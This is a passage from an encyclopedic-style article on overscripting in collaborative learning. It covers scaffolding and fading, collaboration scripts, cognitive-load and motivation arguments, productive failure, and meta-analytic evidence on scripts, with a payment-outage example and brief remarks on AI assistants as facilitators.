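# Overscripting: when step-by-step guidance displaces reasoning, in classrooms and in teams working with AI assistants

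## Scaffolds, scripts and fading

Overscripting is a failure of instructional design in which guidance is so detailed, or aimed at so low a level, that following it replaces the reasoning it was meant to support. The word comes from research on computer-supported collaborative learning (CSCL), the study of how students learn together through computers. Pierre Dillenbourg used it in the title of a 2002 chapter on the risks of applying instructional design to group work. The opposite failure, underscripting, gives a group too little guidance to reach the reasoning the task needs. Educators have argued for more than twenty years about how much guidance is too much. AI assistants have widened the argument because they can coach a student through a proof or run a team's meeting in as much detail as anyone asks for.

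### The scaffold and its removal

A scaffold is temporary help that lets a learner do a task they could not yet do alone. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in a 1976 paper about a tutor who helped young children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. As Stone (1998) recounts in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, the tutor took charge of the parts that were too hard for the child, so that the child could concentrate on the parts they could manage. The 1976 paper listed six kinds of help: catching the child's interest, reducing the number of possible moves, keeping the child on the goal, pointing out the features that matter, containing frustration, and demonstrating an ideal solution.

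Wood, Bruner and Ross meant their help to build a child's understanding of the task, so a finished pyramid did not count as success. They expected the child to need less help each time, whereas builders need the same scaffolding again for the next similar building. Withdrawing help was therefore part of the idea from the start, although the word for it, fading, came later. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, traces the word to a 1989 text by Collins, Brown and Newman, in which a master does less and less as the apprentice improves. Pea, who was a doctoral student in Bruner's Oxford laboratory in the 1970s, does not count support that never fades as a scaffold and calls it "distributed intelligence", an ability that people and their tools have only in combination. An accountant's calculator is an example, because nobody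 plans to take it away.

Educators usually explain scaffolds through the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the distance between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with help. Wood, Bruner and Ross did not cite Vygotsky; according to Stone, Courtney Cazden first made the link explicit in 1979. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, a new translation of a text from the 1930s, Vygotsky (2017) illustrates the zone with two hypothetical children who both test at a mental age of seven. With leading questions and demonstrations, one solves problems two years above that level and the other only six months above it. Vygotsky expected that children would later do alone what they could now do with help.

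Vygotsky thought that teaching learners what they can already do is useless for their development, because it falls outside the zone of proximal development. Help can also entrench the weakness it compensates for. His example was special schools that taught entirely through visual aids because their pupils had difficulty with abstract thought. The pupils grew used to thinking only in pictures and lost what beginnings of abstract thought they had. Vygotsky still wanted schools to use visual aids, but only as a step towards abstraction.

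The evidence for adjusting a tutor's help from moment to moment has weakened. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues taught a block puzzle to 32 three-year-olds in four ways, with eight children in each group. In one group, the tutor gave more explicit help after a failure and less after a success. Those children did best when they later worked alone, although Stone points out that nobody had measured what the children could do beforehand. Smit, de Kleijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds and found no advantage for the adjusted help. Their tutors followed the rule about as accurately as the original ones had (68.9 per cent against 70), so careless tutoring does not explain the difference.

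The children's age might explain the result. Hendrick reports in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that Smit suspects three-year-olds' unsteady attention played a part, and Stone describes a 1993 experiment in which third-graders who got adjusted help with a balance-scale task learned faster and retained more. So the rule may hold for older learners, but its best-known experiment no longer supports it. Smit and colleagues compared ways of giving help and did not test whether to take it away, so their study neither strengthens nor weakens the case for fading. Smit did tell Hendrick that "some moments of well-intended help are not help but control," which comes close to describing overscripting.

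### Collaboration scripts

The 1976 tutor watched one child and reacted. A teacher with ten groups in the room cannot do that, and in groups left to themselves, a few members often do most of the talking and the arguments stay shallow. A collaboration script is a scaffold that tells the members of such a group what to do, in what order and in which roles. The term comes from the cognitive scientists Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who used "script" for people's knowledge of how a familiar situation unfolds, such as who brings the menu in a restaurant. Researchers call people's own knowledge of how to work together an internal script, to distinguish it from the external script that a teacher, an interface or an AI assistant gives the group.

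In *Collaboration scripts*, Kollar, Fischer and Hesse (2006) identified five components of a collaboration script: the learning objectives, the activities, their sequence, the roles, and how the learners receive the instructions. One of their examples, a script for two people studying a text, has all five. The objectives are to learn the content and better ways of studying. Both partners read a passage and put it away. One, the recaller, reports as much of it as possible, while the listener looks out for mistakes and gaps. Then they work out together how to make the material memorable, for instance by tying it to things they already know, and swap roles for the next passage. They may not change this order. In some studies, written instructions followed each paragraph; in others, the researchers trained the pairs beforehand, typically for about an hour, and gave them nothing in writing during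 the work.

Scripts differ in scale. Dillenbourg and Hong (2008), in *The mechanics of CSCL macro scripts*, distinguish macro-scripts, which organise phases and groups, from micro-scripts, which dictate single contributions. A macro-script may organise tasks that last four hours, while a micro-script may dictate turns that last four seconds. In their ArgueGraph macro-script, students answer a questionnaire alone and justify each answer. The teacher then pairs those who disagree most, and each pair must agree on a single answer to every question. The script gives partners something to argue about but doesn't prescribe what they say to each other. In one experiment, the conflicts led pairs to justifications that neither partner had given alone. A micro-script for the same lesson would prompt a student to answer a partner's argument with a counter-argument.

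Dillenbourg and Hong think that whether students are expected to internalise a script matters more than its scale. Designers expect students to internalise a micro-script, so that they keep producing counter-arguments after the prompts are removed. They don't expect this with a macro-script, since students don't need to learn, for example, how to pair up classmates who disagree. Fading therefore matters much more for micro-scripts, which dictate what students contribute, than for macro-scripts, which set up the discussion.

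### One problem, three strengths of guidance

Suppose an online shop's payment service stopped working for forty minutes one afternoon, and three people have to find out why. The developer knows that a release that morning made each payment hold its database connection for longer. The operations engineer has logs showing that the database began refusing connections at 14:10. The support agent knows that a discount email went out at 14:00. No single fact explains the failure, since the release had run all morning without trouble and earlier discount emails had done no harm. The service failed because payments were holding connections for longer when the email brought a rush of customers, and the three can see this only by putting their facts together.

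The lightest guidance is one sentence:

> Find out why the payment service failed, and question each other's explanations before you settle on one.

Stronger guidance sets phases and roles, and is a small macro-script:

1. Alone, for ten minutes, write down what you know about Tuesday and what you think the cause was.
2. Together, for twenty minutes, take the suspected causes one at a time. One of you defends the cause, another looks for facts that do not fit it, and the third keeps a timeline. Change roles for each new cause.
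3. Together, for ten minutes, choose the cause that fits the whole timeline, and note what would prove you wrong.

At full strength the guidance is a micro-script. An on-screen form shows one line at a time and withholds the next until somebody has filled in the blank:

1. The operations engineer completes "The first sign of trouble was … at …".
2. The developer completes "Before that, we had changed …".
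3. The support agent completes "Customers first complained about … at …".
4. The developer completes "One possible cause is … because …".
5. The operations engineer completes "A fact that does not fit this is …".
6. The support agent completes "Have you thought about …?".
7. The developer completes "I would now change my explanation to …".
8. All three complete "We agree that the cause was …".

With the one-sentence version, the developer may take responsibility for the release in the first minute, the others may nod, and the meeting may end with a partial answer, which would be a case of underscripting. The form guarantees that the support agent gets a turn, but it has no blank for the discount email. The three could fill in all eight lines truthfully, agree that the release was the cause, and never ask why the same release had worked all morning. Whether they ask depends on whether they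 treat the fifth and sixth lines as real questions or as boxes to fill.

The question stem in the sixth line comes from Alison King's method for pupils who tutor each other. As Kollar and colleagues describe it, the questioner listens to the answer before choosing what to ask next, giving a hint if the partner is stuck or asking a harder "what would happen if" question if the partner got it right. The form removes that choice and much of the thinking that goes into it.

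How much guidance restricts people depends on how strongly it is enforced as well as how detailed it is. Detailed instructions on a sheet of paper, for example, are easy to ignore. EduTechWiki's *CSCL script* summarises a scale of coercion from Dillenbourg's 2002 chapter, which runs from interfaces that nudge users, through instructions, training and on-screen prompts, to software that blocks any move outside the script. More coercion keeps a group's behaviour closer to the script but also raises the risk of overscripting.

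### Load, performance and learning

One reason to guide people closely is to reduce cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory. Working memory is where a person holds and combines information while thinking, and it has room for only a few unfamiliar items at once. The psychologist John Sweller built a theory of instruction on this limit in the 1980s. In the payment case, some of the load comes from the problem itself, which involves three interacting facts. The rest comes from tasks around the problem, such as working out whose turn it is or what to look at next. Good guidance reduces this second kind of load and leaves more attention for the problem itself. A long list of prompts can add to the load, because people have to read each prompt and fit what they know into it. Some scripts add load deliberately. Dillenbourg and Hong describe scripts that make it harder for partners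 to agree, because partners learn from the effort of reaching agreement. They warn that past a certain point, collaboration breaks down and some members leave the work to others.

Suppose the three fill in the form and find the right cause in half an hour. That shows how they perform with the form in front of them. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes that survive a delay and carry over to new situations, and performance as what an observer can measure during training or straight after it. Better performance in training doesn't always mean more learning. In a 1969 experiment on ladder climbing, a group that rested more than it practised climbed more rungs during training than a group that practised more than it rested, but the second group had caught up by a later test. Spreading practice out usually gives worse results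 on the day than practising one thing over and over, but better results later. Learners tend to mistake a good session for lasting learning.

The test of whether people have learned from guidance is what they can do after the scaffold or assistant is removed. In the payment case, that test would be next month's failure, with a different cause and no form. The experiments that Soderstrom and Bjork review concern motor skills and memory for verbal material, so they give a reason to test groups that follow scripts but don't show how those groups would perform.

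### What an AI assistant can supply

Kollar and colleagues distinguish scaffolds that help with the content of a task from scaffolds that help with the interaction between people. An AI assistant can help with both. It can help with content by supplying the answer, as when it reads the logs, the release notes and the mailing schedule and reports that slower connections coincided with a rush of customers. It can also supply steps for finding the answer, such as listing everything that changed that day and checking each change against the hours when the service still worked. To help with interaction, it can supply rules for how people talk to each other, for example that each person shares one fact the others lack before anyone proposes a cause.

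Each of these leaves the group different work. A group given an answer only has to check it. A group given steps still has to make the inferences but not the plan, though it will need to plan when it meets the next unfamiliar failure. A group given talk rules still has to solve the whole problem. The rules take over only the running of the discussion, which is also a skill that people can fail to develop. A facilitator agent, an AI system that guides a group's process without supplying solutions, mostly gives talk rules and sometimes gives steps.

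Research on scripts rarely distinguishes steps from rules for talking. The definition in *Computerized scripts for enhancing collaborative learning* covers how students form groups, interact and solve the problem. A finding that scripts helped or hurt may therefore be about either steps or talk rules, and it applies to an AI assistant only if the assistant supplies the same thing. Even an answer can be a scaffold. Demonstration was one of the six kinds of help described in 1976, and the child was expected to build the next pyramid alone.

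## The case that heavy guidance displaces thinking

Pierre Dillenbourg, who named overscripting, designed scripts himself, including ArgueGraph, and did not want teachers to leave groups alone. His chapter, *Over-scripting CSCL* (2002), analyzed the "syntax" and "semantics" of example scripts and gave reasons to expect harm, but did not measure it. Years later, *Structuring CSCL through Collaborative Techniques and Scripts* still called overscripting a "hypothesized danger".

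*Computerized scripts for enhancing collaborative learning* also distinguishes a script's syntax from its semantics. The syntax is the sequence of phases, each with five attributes. The semantics are the designer's reasons for choosing those phases, above all the mechanism that should prompt useful talk. Designers can combine phases and attributes into any teaching method, including methods that don't involve collaboration, so a complete, orderly script can still give students no reason to work together. The worry was whether "the fun and the richness of group interactions" would survive the search for effectiveness.

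### What scripts are for

In *Designing Integrative Scripts* (2007), Dillenbourg and Jermann explained why they used scripts. Whether a group learns depends on its members, the task and the medium, and these conditions interact in so many ways that no teacher can guarantee a result. The best predictor of learning is how richly the students interact, that is, whether they resolve conflicts, explain things in detail and keep each other's work on course. A script is meant to make such interaction more likely.

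Their design principle was "Split Where Interaction Should Happen". The designer divides something the group needs among the students, who have to talk to put it back together. In their ConceptGrid script, used in a master's course on educational software, four students each take a role. Three represent theorists such as the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, and the fourth, "Saint-Thomas", doubts that the software works. Each student reads three papers for the role and defines some of the concepts alone. The group then arranges all the concepts in a grid and writes a short text on how each one relates to its neighbours. Nobody has read enough to do this alone, so the students have to explain their concepts to each other.

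Dillenbourg and Jermann did not object to constraint as such, and one of their own observations favours it. They ran ArgueGraph in two software environments, one that let a pair enter only a single answer to each question and one that allowed more subtle answers. Pairs argued more intensively in the first, presumably because they could not avoid a disagreement by recording both opinions. The case against heavy guidance therefore has to be about which constraints do harm, and how.

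### Five ways to spoil a collaboration

With credit to the 2002 chapter, Dillenbourg and Jermann listed five ways in which a script can make collaboration sterile.

A script can make it hard for people to say what they want to say. If the software has no button for what a student wants to say, the student either gives up or misuses another button. In the payment case, the support agent filling in the form would have to leave out the discount email or put it in a blank meant for something else. Dillenbourg and Jermann thought this risk was greatest in scripts that are both fine-grained and strongly enforced.

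A script can also interfere with how people solve problems. In the Studio script, students spent a year designing educational software in fixed phases, from defining goals to programming. Some preferred to think about the whole design at once, and rejected what they saw as an artificial sequence. ConceptGrid has a milder version of this problem, since concepts are easier to draw in a free-form map than to fit into a grid. When such demands go too far, they can make a task so hard that students lose the motivation to do it.

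Next on the list is the cognitive load of following the script on top of doing the task.

The other two concern sincerity. A student normally asks a classmate a question to learn the answer, whereas a teacher usually knows it already. When a script requires questions, students may start asking them as a teacher would, without needing the answer. Dillenbourg and Jermann called this "didactising" the interaction. Lastly, collaboration needs a shared goal, and students may never adopt the script's goals as their own. The more pieces a script cuts the work into, the harder it is for students to forget that they are doing an exercise.

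The list mixes symptoms with causes. Two causes account for most of the list: the instructions use up attention, and people lose control of the work and stop caring about it. Research on productive failure later added a third, that guidance prevents mistakes people would have learned from. These causes lead to different predictions.

### Attention spent on the instructions

The clearest example in Dillenbourg and Jermann's own teaching is UniverSanté, a public health course shared by universities in Geneva, Beirut, Monastir and Yaoundé. Its script had seven phases. Students discussed a clinical case, compared notes with another group in their own country, wrote a fact sheet on the disease there, compared it with the other three countries' sheets, examined how the statistics had been produced, corrected their sheet and proposed a health strategy. The designers knew the script was complicated,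 so they provided a diagram and close support from teaching assistants. The students and even some of the tutors still could not form a clear picture of what to do, and their work drifted from the plan.

The UniverSanté script was hardly coercive, and tutors had to keep reminding people to follow it. The TEL Thesaurus entry *Collaboration script*, which Dillenbourg edited, mentions only rigidity in its definition of overscripting, but UniverSanté suggests that a loose script can also fail if it is complicated enough. The evidence is thin because the designers were reporting on their own course without a comparison group, and confusion about a procedure does not prove that students thought less about public health.

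Dillenbourg and Jermann also gave the opposite hypothesis, that a script reduces cognitive load because the group has less to organise. Both effects could occur in the same group, and the net effect would depend on how hard the script is to follow and how much organising the group would otherwise have to do.

What people talk about can help show whether instructions use up their attention. If they do, script talk, meaning talk about the instructions and progress through them, should increase as a script gets longer or more complicated, and talk about the problem should decrease. A fair comparison also has to count unscripted groups' talk about who does what. Discussion should be shallower, or solutions worse, during the session itself. The harm should shrink with practice, once people have internalised the script and no longer need to think about it. If a script still did as much harm at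 the tenth use as at the first, the harm would need another explanation.

### Loss of control and motivation

The second mechanism comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards. They hold that people work hardest at an activity when they do it for their own reasons, and that this motivation depends on three needs: autonomy (a sense that one's actions are one's own), competence and relatedness to other people. Surveillance, deadlines and rewards can weaken this motivation when people experience them as control. A detailed script threatens autonomy most directly, because someone else has already decided what each person does next.

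The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner brought the theory into the debate in *Three worlds of CSCL* (2002), the lecture that opens the volume containing Dillenbourg's chapter. He asked who decides what each member of a group does and which solution is best. He cited a 1988 study by Kinzie, Sullivan and Berdel in which students who had more control over their lessons became more interested in learning, enjoyed it more and eventually did better.

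Kirschner's theoretical support is weaker than it looks. He quoted a passage on how losing autonomy reduces intrinsic motivation, or interest in an activity for its own sake. But the passage is about rewards for good performance, and it comes from a paper by Cameron, Banko and Pierce, subtitled "The myth continues", that describes the theory in order to dispute it. Even if rewards do weaken motivation, a script is not a reward, and students may see a list of steps as help.

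Kirschner also acknowledged evidence on the other side. College students often make poor use of control over their own lessons, perhaps because they can't judge what a task demands or what they still need to learn. Richard Snow, who pioneered research on how teaching methods suit different learners, argued that giving students control can widen the differences between them. In a 1998 study, learners classed as active did best when others controlled the lesson closely, while those classed as reflective did best when they had choices. Kirschner concluded that no single level of control suits everyone.

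Scripts can also take over a skill that groups would otherwise practise. Dillenbourg and Hong note that when two students work together, one often handles the details while the other monitors the whole, and they may swap roles. Under some conditions, students internalise this and get better at regulating their own work. A script that fixes who monitors whom gives both students practice at monitoring if they rotate, but it takes away the decision about when monitoring is needed. Dillenbourg and Hong thought this loss was worth accepting. They imagined a see-saw table where the student at the low end could move the objects and the student at the high end could see the whole.

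Software makes the loss of control worse because a program can rarely change its plan when a lesson takes an unexpected turn, as a good teacher would. Dillenbourg and Jermann distinguished restrictions that serve a teaching purpose, such as ArgueGraph's single answer, from restrictions that result only from turning the script into code, and only the first kind can be justified. *Flexibility in macro-scripts for computer-supported collaborative learning* concludes that teachers and students must both be able to change parts of a script while it runs. It also warns that a script that is too flexible will not produce the interactions it was written for.

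Fifteen years after Dillenbourg's chapter, the criticism of scripts had become about who has power over the learning. For *Visions of CSCL*, Wise and Schwarz (2017) interviewed members of the field, presented drafts in public and turned the results into eight "provocations". The second was to put learner agency, meaning learners' control over what they do, ahead of collaboration scripts. Dillenbourg had asked how to write scripts that do not spoil collaboration, whereas this provocation was about whether scripting should be the priority at all. Wise and Schwarz wrote each provocation as a dialogue between a character who attacks the status quo and another who defends what the field has built, and they left all eight unresolved. The sixth was to make adaptive support a top priority, which is hard to reconcile with the second unless learners have some say in how the support adapts. The paper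 is good evidence that specialists were still divided, but it does not test the criticism. The organisers of an ISLS 2026 symposium on CSCL and the learning sciences returned to the same provocations.

If scripts do harm by taking away people's control, how strictly they are enforced should matter more than how many instructions they contain. Eight steps that a group chose, or may skip, should do less damage than three that the software enforces. People who lose control should report less interest and put in less effort, and some should do only the minimum needed to reach the next screen. Transactive talk, in which one person builds on, questions or corrects what another has said, should become rarer even when everyone fills in every prompt. Practice would not solve this, because people who know a script by heart may resent it more. So far, pooled experiments show no clear loss of motivation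 among students who follow scripts, though they leave open whether particular scripts, or strongly enforced ones, reduce it.

### Mistakes that people never get to make

If guidance keeps a group from making any mistakes, its members may reach the answer without learning why other approaches fail. In *Productive Failure*, Manu Kapur, a learning scientist then in Singapore, objected that research on scaffolding looked at what groups gain from it and ignored what they lose. He uses "productive failure" for attempts at a problem that go badly at the time but prepare people to learn more afterwards.

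In 2009 Kapur and Charles Kinzer published an experiment meant to confirm an earlier result of this kind. They randomly assigned 177 eleventh-grade science students to solve either well-structured or ill-structured physics problems in groups, working through a computer. Neither condition included a script or other scaffold. Afterwards every student worked alone, first on well-structured problems and then on ill-structured ones.

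In one problem, students act as lawyers for a driver fined for speeding after he braked hard to avoid a boy who ran into the road. The well-structured version is a single paragraph that gives a skid mark of 15 metres, a speed limit of 55 kilometres per hour and a coefficient of friction of 0.6, along with some irrelevant numbers. The ill-structured version spreads the facts over a letter from a senior partner, an eyewitness account, a police report, medical results and a conversation with a mechanic, who talks about worn tyres and puts the coefficient between 0.6 and 0.7.

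Both versions use the same physics. A car that skids to a stop over a distance *d* was travelling at *v* = √(2*μgd*), where *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The weights of car and driver cancel out. A coefficient of 0.6 gives about 48 kilometres per hour and 0.7 gives about 52, so the driver was under the limit either way. Students with the short version can put the numbers into the formula. Those with the long version have to realise that they need a coefficient of friction, find it in the mechanic's remarks, and check that the uncertainty doesn't change the verdict. They also have to work out that the tyres help their client, since a car with less grip leaves the same mark at a lower speed.

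The groups with ill-structured problems struggled to define, analyse and solve them, and mostly failed. Yet when their members later worked alone, they did better than the other students on both near transfer (problems close to what they had practised) and far transfer (problems further from it). Neither differences in prior knowledge nor the quality of the groups' solutions explained the result. Kapur and Kinzer attributed it to how the groups had worked.

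Critics of scripting often cite this result, but the experiment compared two kinds of problem and did not test a script. The result is evidence against heavy guidance only if structuring a problem is a form of guidance. Kapur takes that view and describes groups with well-structured problems as "scaffolded". The comparison applies to an AI assistant that separates the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones before a team starts work. It applies less well to a collaboration script, because a group can follow a script for challenging each other's explanations while the problem itself stays messy, so the group can still make mistakes and learn from them.

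Other research supports the idea that tidy problems teach less. According to Kirschner, Rand Spiro and colleagues found in 1988 that typical school problems had such obvious solutions that many students could not cope with realistic ones later. Kirschner still wanted teachers to break realistic tasks into nontrivial parts, because the full complexity of a real task usually gets in the way of learning.

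Productive failure also concerns when to guide people, and gives little support to never guiding them. In lessons later based on this research, students first attempt a problem they cannot yet solve, and a teacher then explains the solution. In pooled experiments comparing the two orders, students who tried the problem first learned more on average than students who got the explanation first. The trend was reversed for pupils in the second to fifth grades and for general skills not tied to a subject. The exception for general skills matters here because many scripts exist to teach one, such as arguing well.

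If heavy guidance does harm by preventing mistakes people would have learned from, the harm should be invisible while the guidance is in place. Closely guided groups should work faster, make fewer errors and produce better solutions, but then do worse on a test without the scaffold or assistant. The gap should be widest on unfamiliar problems, where people have to decide for themselves which facts matter. If the problem is overloaded attention, nearly the reverse should happen, with poor work during the session and some recovery once the instructions are gone. Researchers who measure only the finished product could therefore detect the overload, but they would count the missing mistakes as a success.

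## The case that groups need detailed guidance

All three mechanisms depend on the assumption that a group without a script would do the reasoning that a script displaces. Supporters of detailed guidance think most groups would not. They consider underscripting a much more common failure than overscripting, because any group given only a task is at risk of it, while overscripting can happen only when somebody has designed a script.

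### What groups do when left alone

Radkowitsch, Vogel and Fischer (2020), in *Good for learning, bad for motivation?*, cite research in which unguided learners failed to reach higher-level argument and ignored facts that only some members knew. They also mention social loafing, where people work less hard when others share the job, and the "sucker effect", where members who notice the loafing work less too. Jiao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration scripts in computer-supported collaborative learning*, add that some members stay silent, even in classrooms with plenty of technology.

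One of these failures can lead to another. If the support agent in the payment case leaves the talking to the two engineers, the group never hears about the discount email. Nobody will notice, because the release is a believable cause and the engineers don't know about the email. A single talk rule, that everyone shares a fact first, might prevent this and would take two minutes.

Both papers cite these problems as reasons to study scripts but do not measure how common they are. To explain the problems, both draw on the script theory of guidance, which Frank Fischer and three colleagues published in 2013. According to the theory, people argue badly in groups because they lack a suitable internal script. Students who have never learned to look for counter-arguments will not start just because a teacher has put them in a group. An external script supplies the missing routine, and with practice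 they internalise it. A learner who doesn't know how to challenge an explanation has no real choice about when to do it, which is a reply to critics who worry that scripts take decisions away from learners.

### The argument from working memory

The best-known attack on light guidance, *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006), is about teaching in general. It argues that novices learn little when they have to discover things for themselves. Paul Kirschner had raised the question of learners' control only four years earlier.

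The three define learning as a change in long-term memory, and they use chess to show how heavily skill depends on it. Expert players who glimpse a position from a real game can rebuild it far better than novices, because they have a large store of familiar patterns. They have no such advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

New information has to pass through working memory, where people can hold perhaps four to seven items, can probably work on only two or three at once, and lose almost all of them within thirty seconds unless they rehearse them. A novice who searches for a solution uses up this capacity on the search, and may find the answer but remember nothing about why it worked. These limits don't apply to familiar material, so experts can explore a problem with much less strain on working memory.

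The main evidence is the worked-example effect. Sweller and Graham Cooper found in 1985 that algebra students learned more from studying solved problems than from solving equivalent problems themselves, and other researchers have repeated the result with many kinds of material. Kirschner and colleagues also cite a 2004 experiment by David Klahr and Milena Nigam, in which science learners learned far more from direct instruction than from discovery. The few who succeeded by discovery showed no sign of better learning, which counts against the idea that people need to make their own mistakes.

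Their closest example to a collaboration script is the process worksheet, which describes the phases of solving a problem and gives hints for each. Law students who had one built more coherent and accurate cases than students who had to work out the procedure themselves. But they could use the worksheet while they worked, so the result shows better performance with it and doesn't show what they could have done without it.

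The argument supports scripts less than it seems to, because a worked example gives people the solution, while most scripts leave the group to find it. Replying to critics in *Why Minimally Guided Teaching Techniques Do Not Work*, Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) called a complete solution "the ultimate scaffold". They pointed out that coordinating and communicating with group members also takes up working memory, and asked why schools don't teach collaboration separately. Taken to its conclusion, their argument would mean replacing much group problem solving with explanation.

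A worked example also requires someone who already knows the solution. A manager can show new staff how an earlier payment failure happened, but has no worked example to give them during a new one. The argument still lends some support to Dillenbourg and Jermann's hypothesis that a script can reduce cognitive load.

### What the pooled experiments found

Single experiments on scripts disagree, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. Vogel, Wecker and colleagues (2016), in *Socio-Cognitive Scaffolding with Computer-Supported Collaboration Scripts*, pooled 24 studies with 2,825 participants, who used the scripts for about four hours on average. Radkowitsch and colleagues pooled 53 studies with 5,616 learners. Both meta-analyses compared groups that collaborated through computers with and without a script.

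Different studies use different tests, so a meta-analysis converts each result into an effect size:

*d* = (average score with a script − average score without one) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If it is 10 points on a test, a *d* of 0.20 means scripted students scored 2 points higher on average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Radkowitsch and colleagues call their measure *g*, but both teams corrected for small samples in the same way, so their figures are comparable. Both assumed that the true effect varies from script to script. A pooled figure is therefore an average over many scripts, some of which may do harm.

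Vogel and colleagues found an effect size (*d*) of 0.20 for subject knowledge and 0.95 for collaboration skills, such as arguing or giving feedback. If scores follow a normal curve, the average scripted student would beat about 58 per cent of unscripted students on knowledge and 83 per cent on collaboration skills. The collaboration figure falls to 0.65 without two extreme results. Radkowitsch and colleagues found 0.24 for knowledge and 0.72 for collaboration skills, or 0.59 without two extreme results.

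Freydis Vogel and Frank Fischer worked on both analyses, and the later team reused the earlier search terms and included many of the same studies, so the second analysis is not an independent check on the first. It does show that the small gain in knowledge held up after the team added newer experiments.

Supporters of scripts can also use these figures against the idea that guidance does hidden harm by preventing useful mistakes. Radkowitsch and colleagues counted only what people could do after the session, not how they performed during it. Scripted students were still slightly ahead at recalling material (0.27) and applying it (0.21). In one of the experiments, which Lee published in 2018, their lead on application tests grew from about 0.15 straight after the lesson to 0.57 on a delayed test. Hidden harm would produce the opposite pattern, though this is a single experiment with 85 students.

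The large effect on collaboration skills warrants more caution. Radkowitsch and colleagues suspect that some studies found very large effects because their tests closely matched what the script had taught. A student who has spent an hour filling in prompts for claims and evidence should do well on a test that requires them, but might not argue better in an ordinary meeting. No study in their analysis measured the effect on coordination skills, such as planning and monitoring a group's work, the skills a script seems most likely to take over.

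A script can hinder learning even though the average effect is positive. Unscripted groups did better in about a third of the knowledge comparisons that Vogel and colleagues list. Some of that is chance, but Radkowitsch and colleagues estimate that true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.20 around an average of 0.24, which implies that roughly one script in nine reduces what people learn about the subject.

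### Which scripts did best

Vogel and colleagues compared scripts that prompt transactive talk with scripts that don't, as well as different amounts of help with the subject matter and different levels of detail. The loosest scripts mainly set phases, such as "discuss the suspected causes together". More detailed scripts assign activities within a phase, so that one person defends a cause while another looks for facts against it. The most detailed scripts spell out the mental steps within an activity, as the payment form does with its prompts for a cause and then a "because".

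The table gives the average effect for each kind of script, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Kind of script | Subject knowledge | Collaboration skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts transactive talk | 0.22 (27) | 0.62 (9) |
| Does not prompt transactive talk | 0.05 (6) | 2.15 (3) |
| No help with content | 0.18 (7) | too few to estimate (1) |
| Background information only | 0.14 (16) | 1.13 (8) |
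| Content scaffolds, such as worked examples | 0.30 (10) | 0.70 (3) |
| Mainly sets phases | −0.06 (4) | 0.62 (2) |
| Mainly assigns activities | 0.28 (15) | 0.63 (5) |
| Mainly spells out mental steps | 0.19 (14) | 1.47 (5) |

Scripts with transactive prompts and scripts combined with content scaffolds did better for subject knowledge, as Vogel and colleagues had expected, but neither difference was statistically significant. Unexpectedly, scripts without transactive prompts did much better for collaboration skills. This finding depends largely on the two extreme results, because removing them leaves only one comparison that tested a script without transactive prompts.

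The figures for detail are the most relevant to overscripting. The loosest scripts did worst on knowledge, and the most detailed did best on collaboration skills, even without the extreme results (1.22). These differences were not significant either, but if detail usually did harm, the most detailed scripts should have done worst. Vogel and colleagues suggest that many of the students started with poor collaboration skills and needed the detail.

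### Motivation

Radkowitsch and colleagues were the first to pool the evidence on whether scripts reduce motivation, as critics claim. Across nine independent comparisons, they found a *g* of 0.13 in favour of scripts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.27. The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't show that scripts increase motivation, but the lower end is close enough to zero to make a sizeable average loss very unlikely.

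That answers the charge as a general claim about scripts, which is how critics have often put it. Radkowitsch and colleagues wrote that the research community had "overblown" the overscripting effect, but conceded that the evidence might not be enough to refute the criticism completely. Critics expect the damage to come from strongly enforced scripts, and nine comparisons are too few to separate those from loose ones. The estimated variation between studies is consistent with about one script in six reducing motivation somewhat, but that estimate is very rough because there are so few studies.

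An average near zero can also hide opposite effects when motivation is reduced to a single score. In self-determination theory's terms, a script may make people feel more competent but less autonomous. Jiao and colleagues report one study in which scripting increased students' confidence in their academic ability but reduced the value they saw in the task.

The effect also depends on the setting. In a 2016 study by Peterson and Roseth, a script made no clear difference to motivation when students worked at the same time, but increased it when they contributed at different times. In a 2019 study by Taylor and Baek, school pupils were more motivated when their roles rotated than when they stayed fixed. But on the knowledge test, pupils with fixed roles did better than unscripted pupils (0.54), while pupils with rotating roles did worse than unscripted pupils (−0.37).

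Motivation is a poor guide to learning. Kirschner and colleagues cite a 1982 review by Richard Clark, in which weaker students who chose less guided courses tended to enjoy them but learned less. Even if a script made work less enjoyable, students could still learn more with it.

### The newer studies

Jiao and colleagues reviewed 53 studies from 2011 to 2024 and categorized the findings but did not pool effect sizes. Of the 35 studies that measured knowledge or similar outcomes, 22 reported a positive effect, 11 found no significant effect, and 2 had mixed results.

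There were twice as many positive findings as null ones, but this count ignores the size of each effect. Fifteen of the 53 studies had 50 participants or fewer, so some of the null findings may come from studies too small to detect a modest gain. Some of the positive findings are weak too. One is that most participants' reports were good enough to pass, and several others describe improvement over time, which might have happened without a script. The count is consistent with the small average gain in the meta-analyses but adds little evidence for it.

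The review is more useful on how learners interact while they work. Of 17 studies of interaction, 13 found positive effects, often more messages, questions or feedback. Effects on its quality ranged from positive to negative. Jiao and colleagues suggest that in short experiments learners may follow the instructions without taking in the principles behind them, much as the payment team might treat the form's questions as boxes to fill.

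Jiao and colleagues describe the effects on engagement as consistently positive, but their table lists three studies in which scripted students did less of some things. In all three, students spent less effort organising the work. That could be the saving of effort that supporters want or the loss of practice that critics fear, and researchers cannot tell which by counting messages.

### Some structure or more structure

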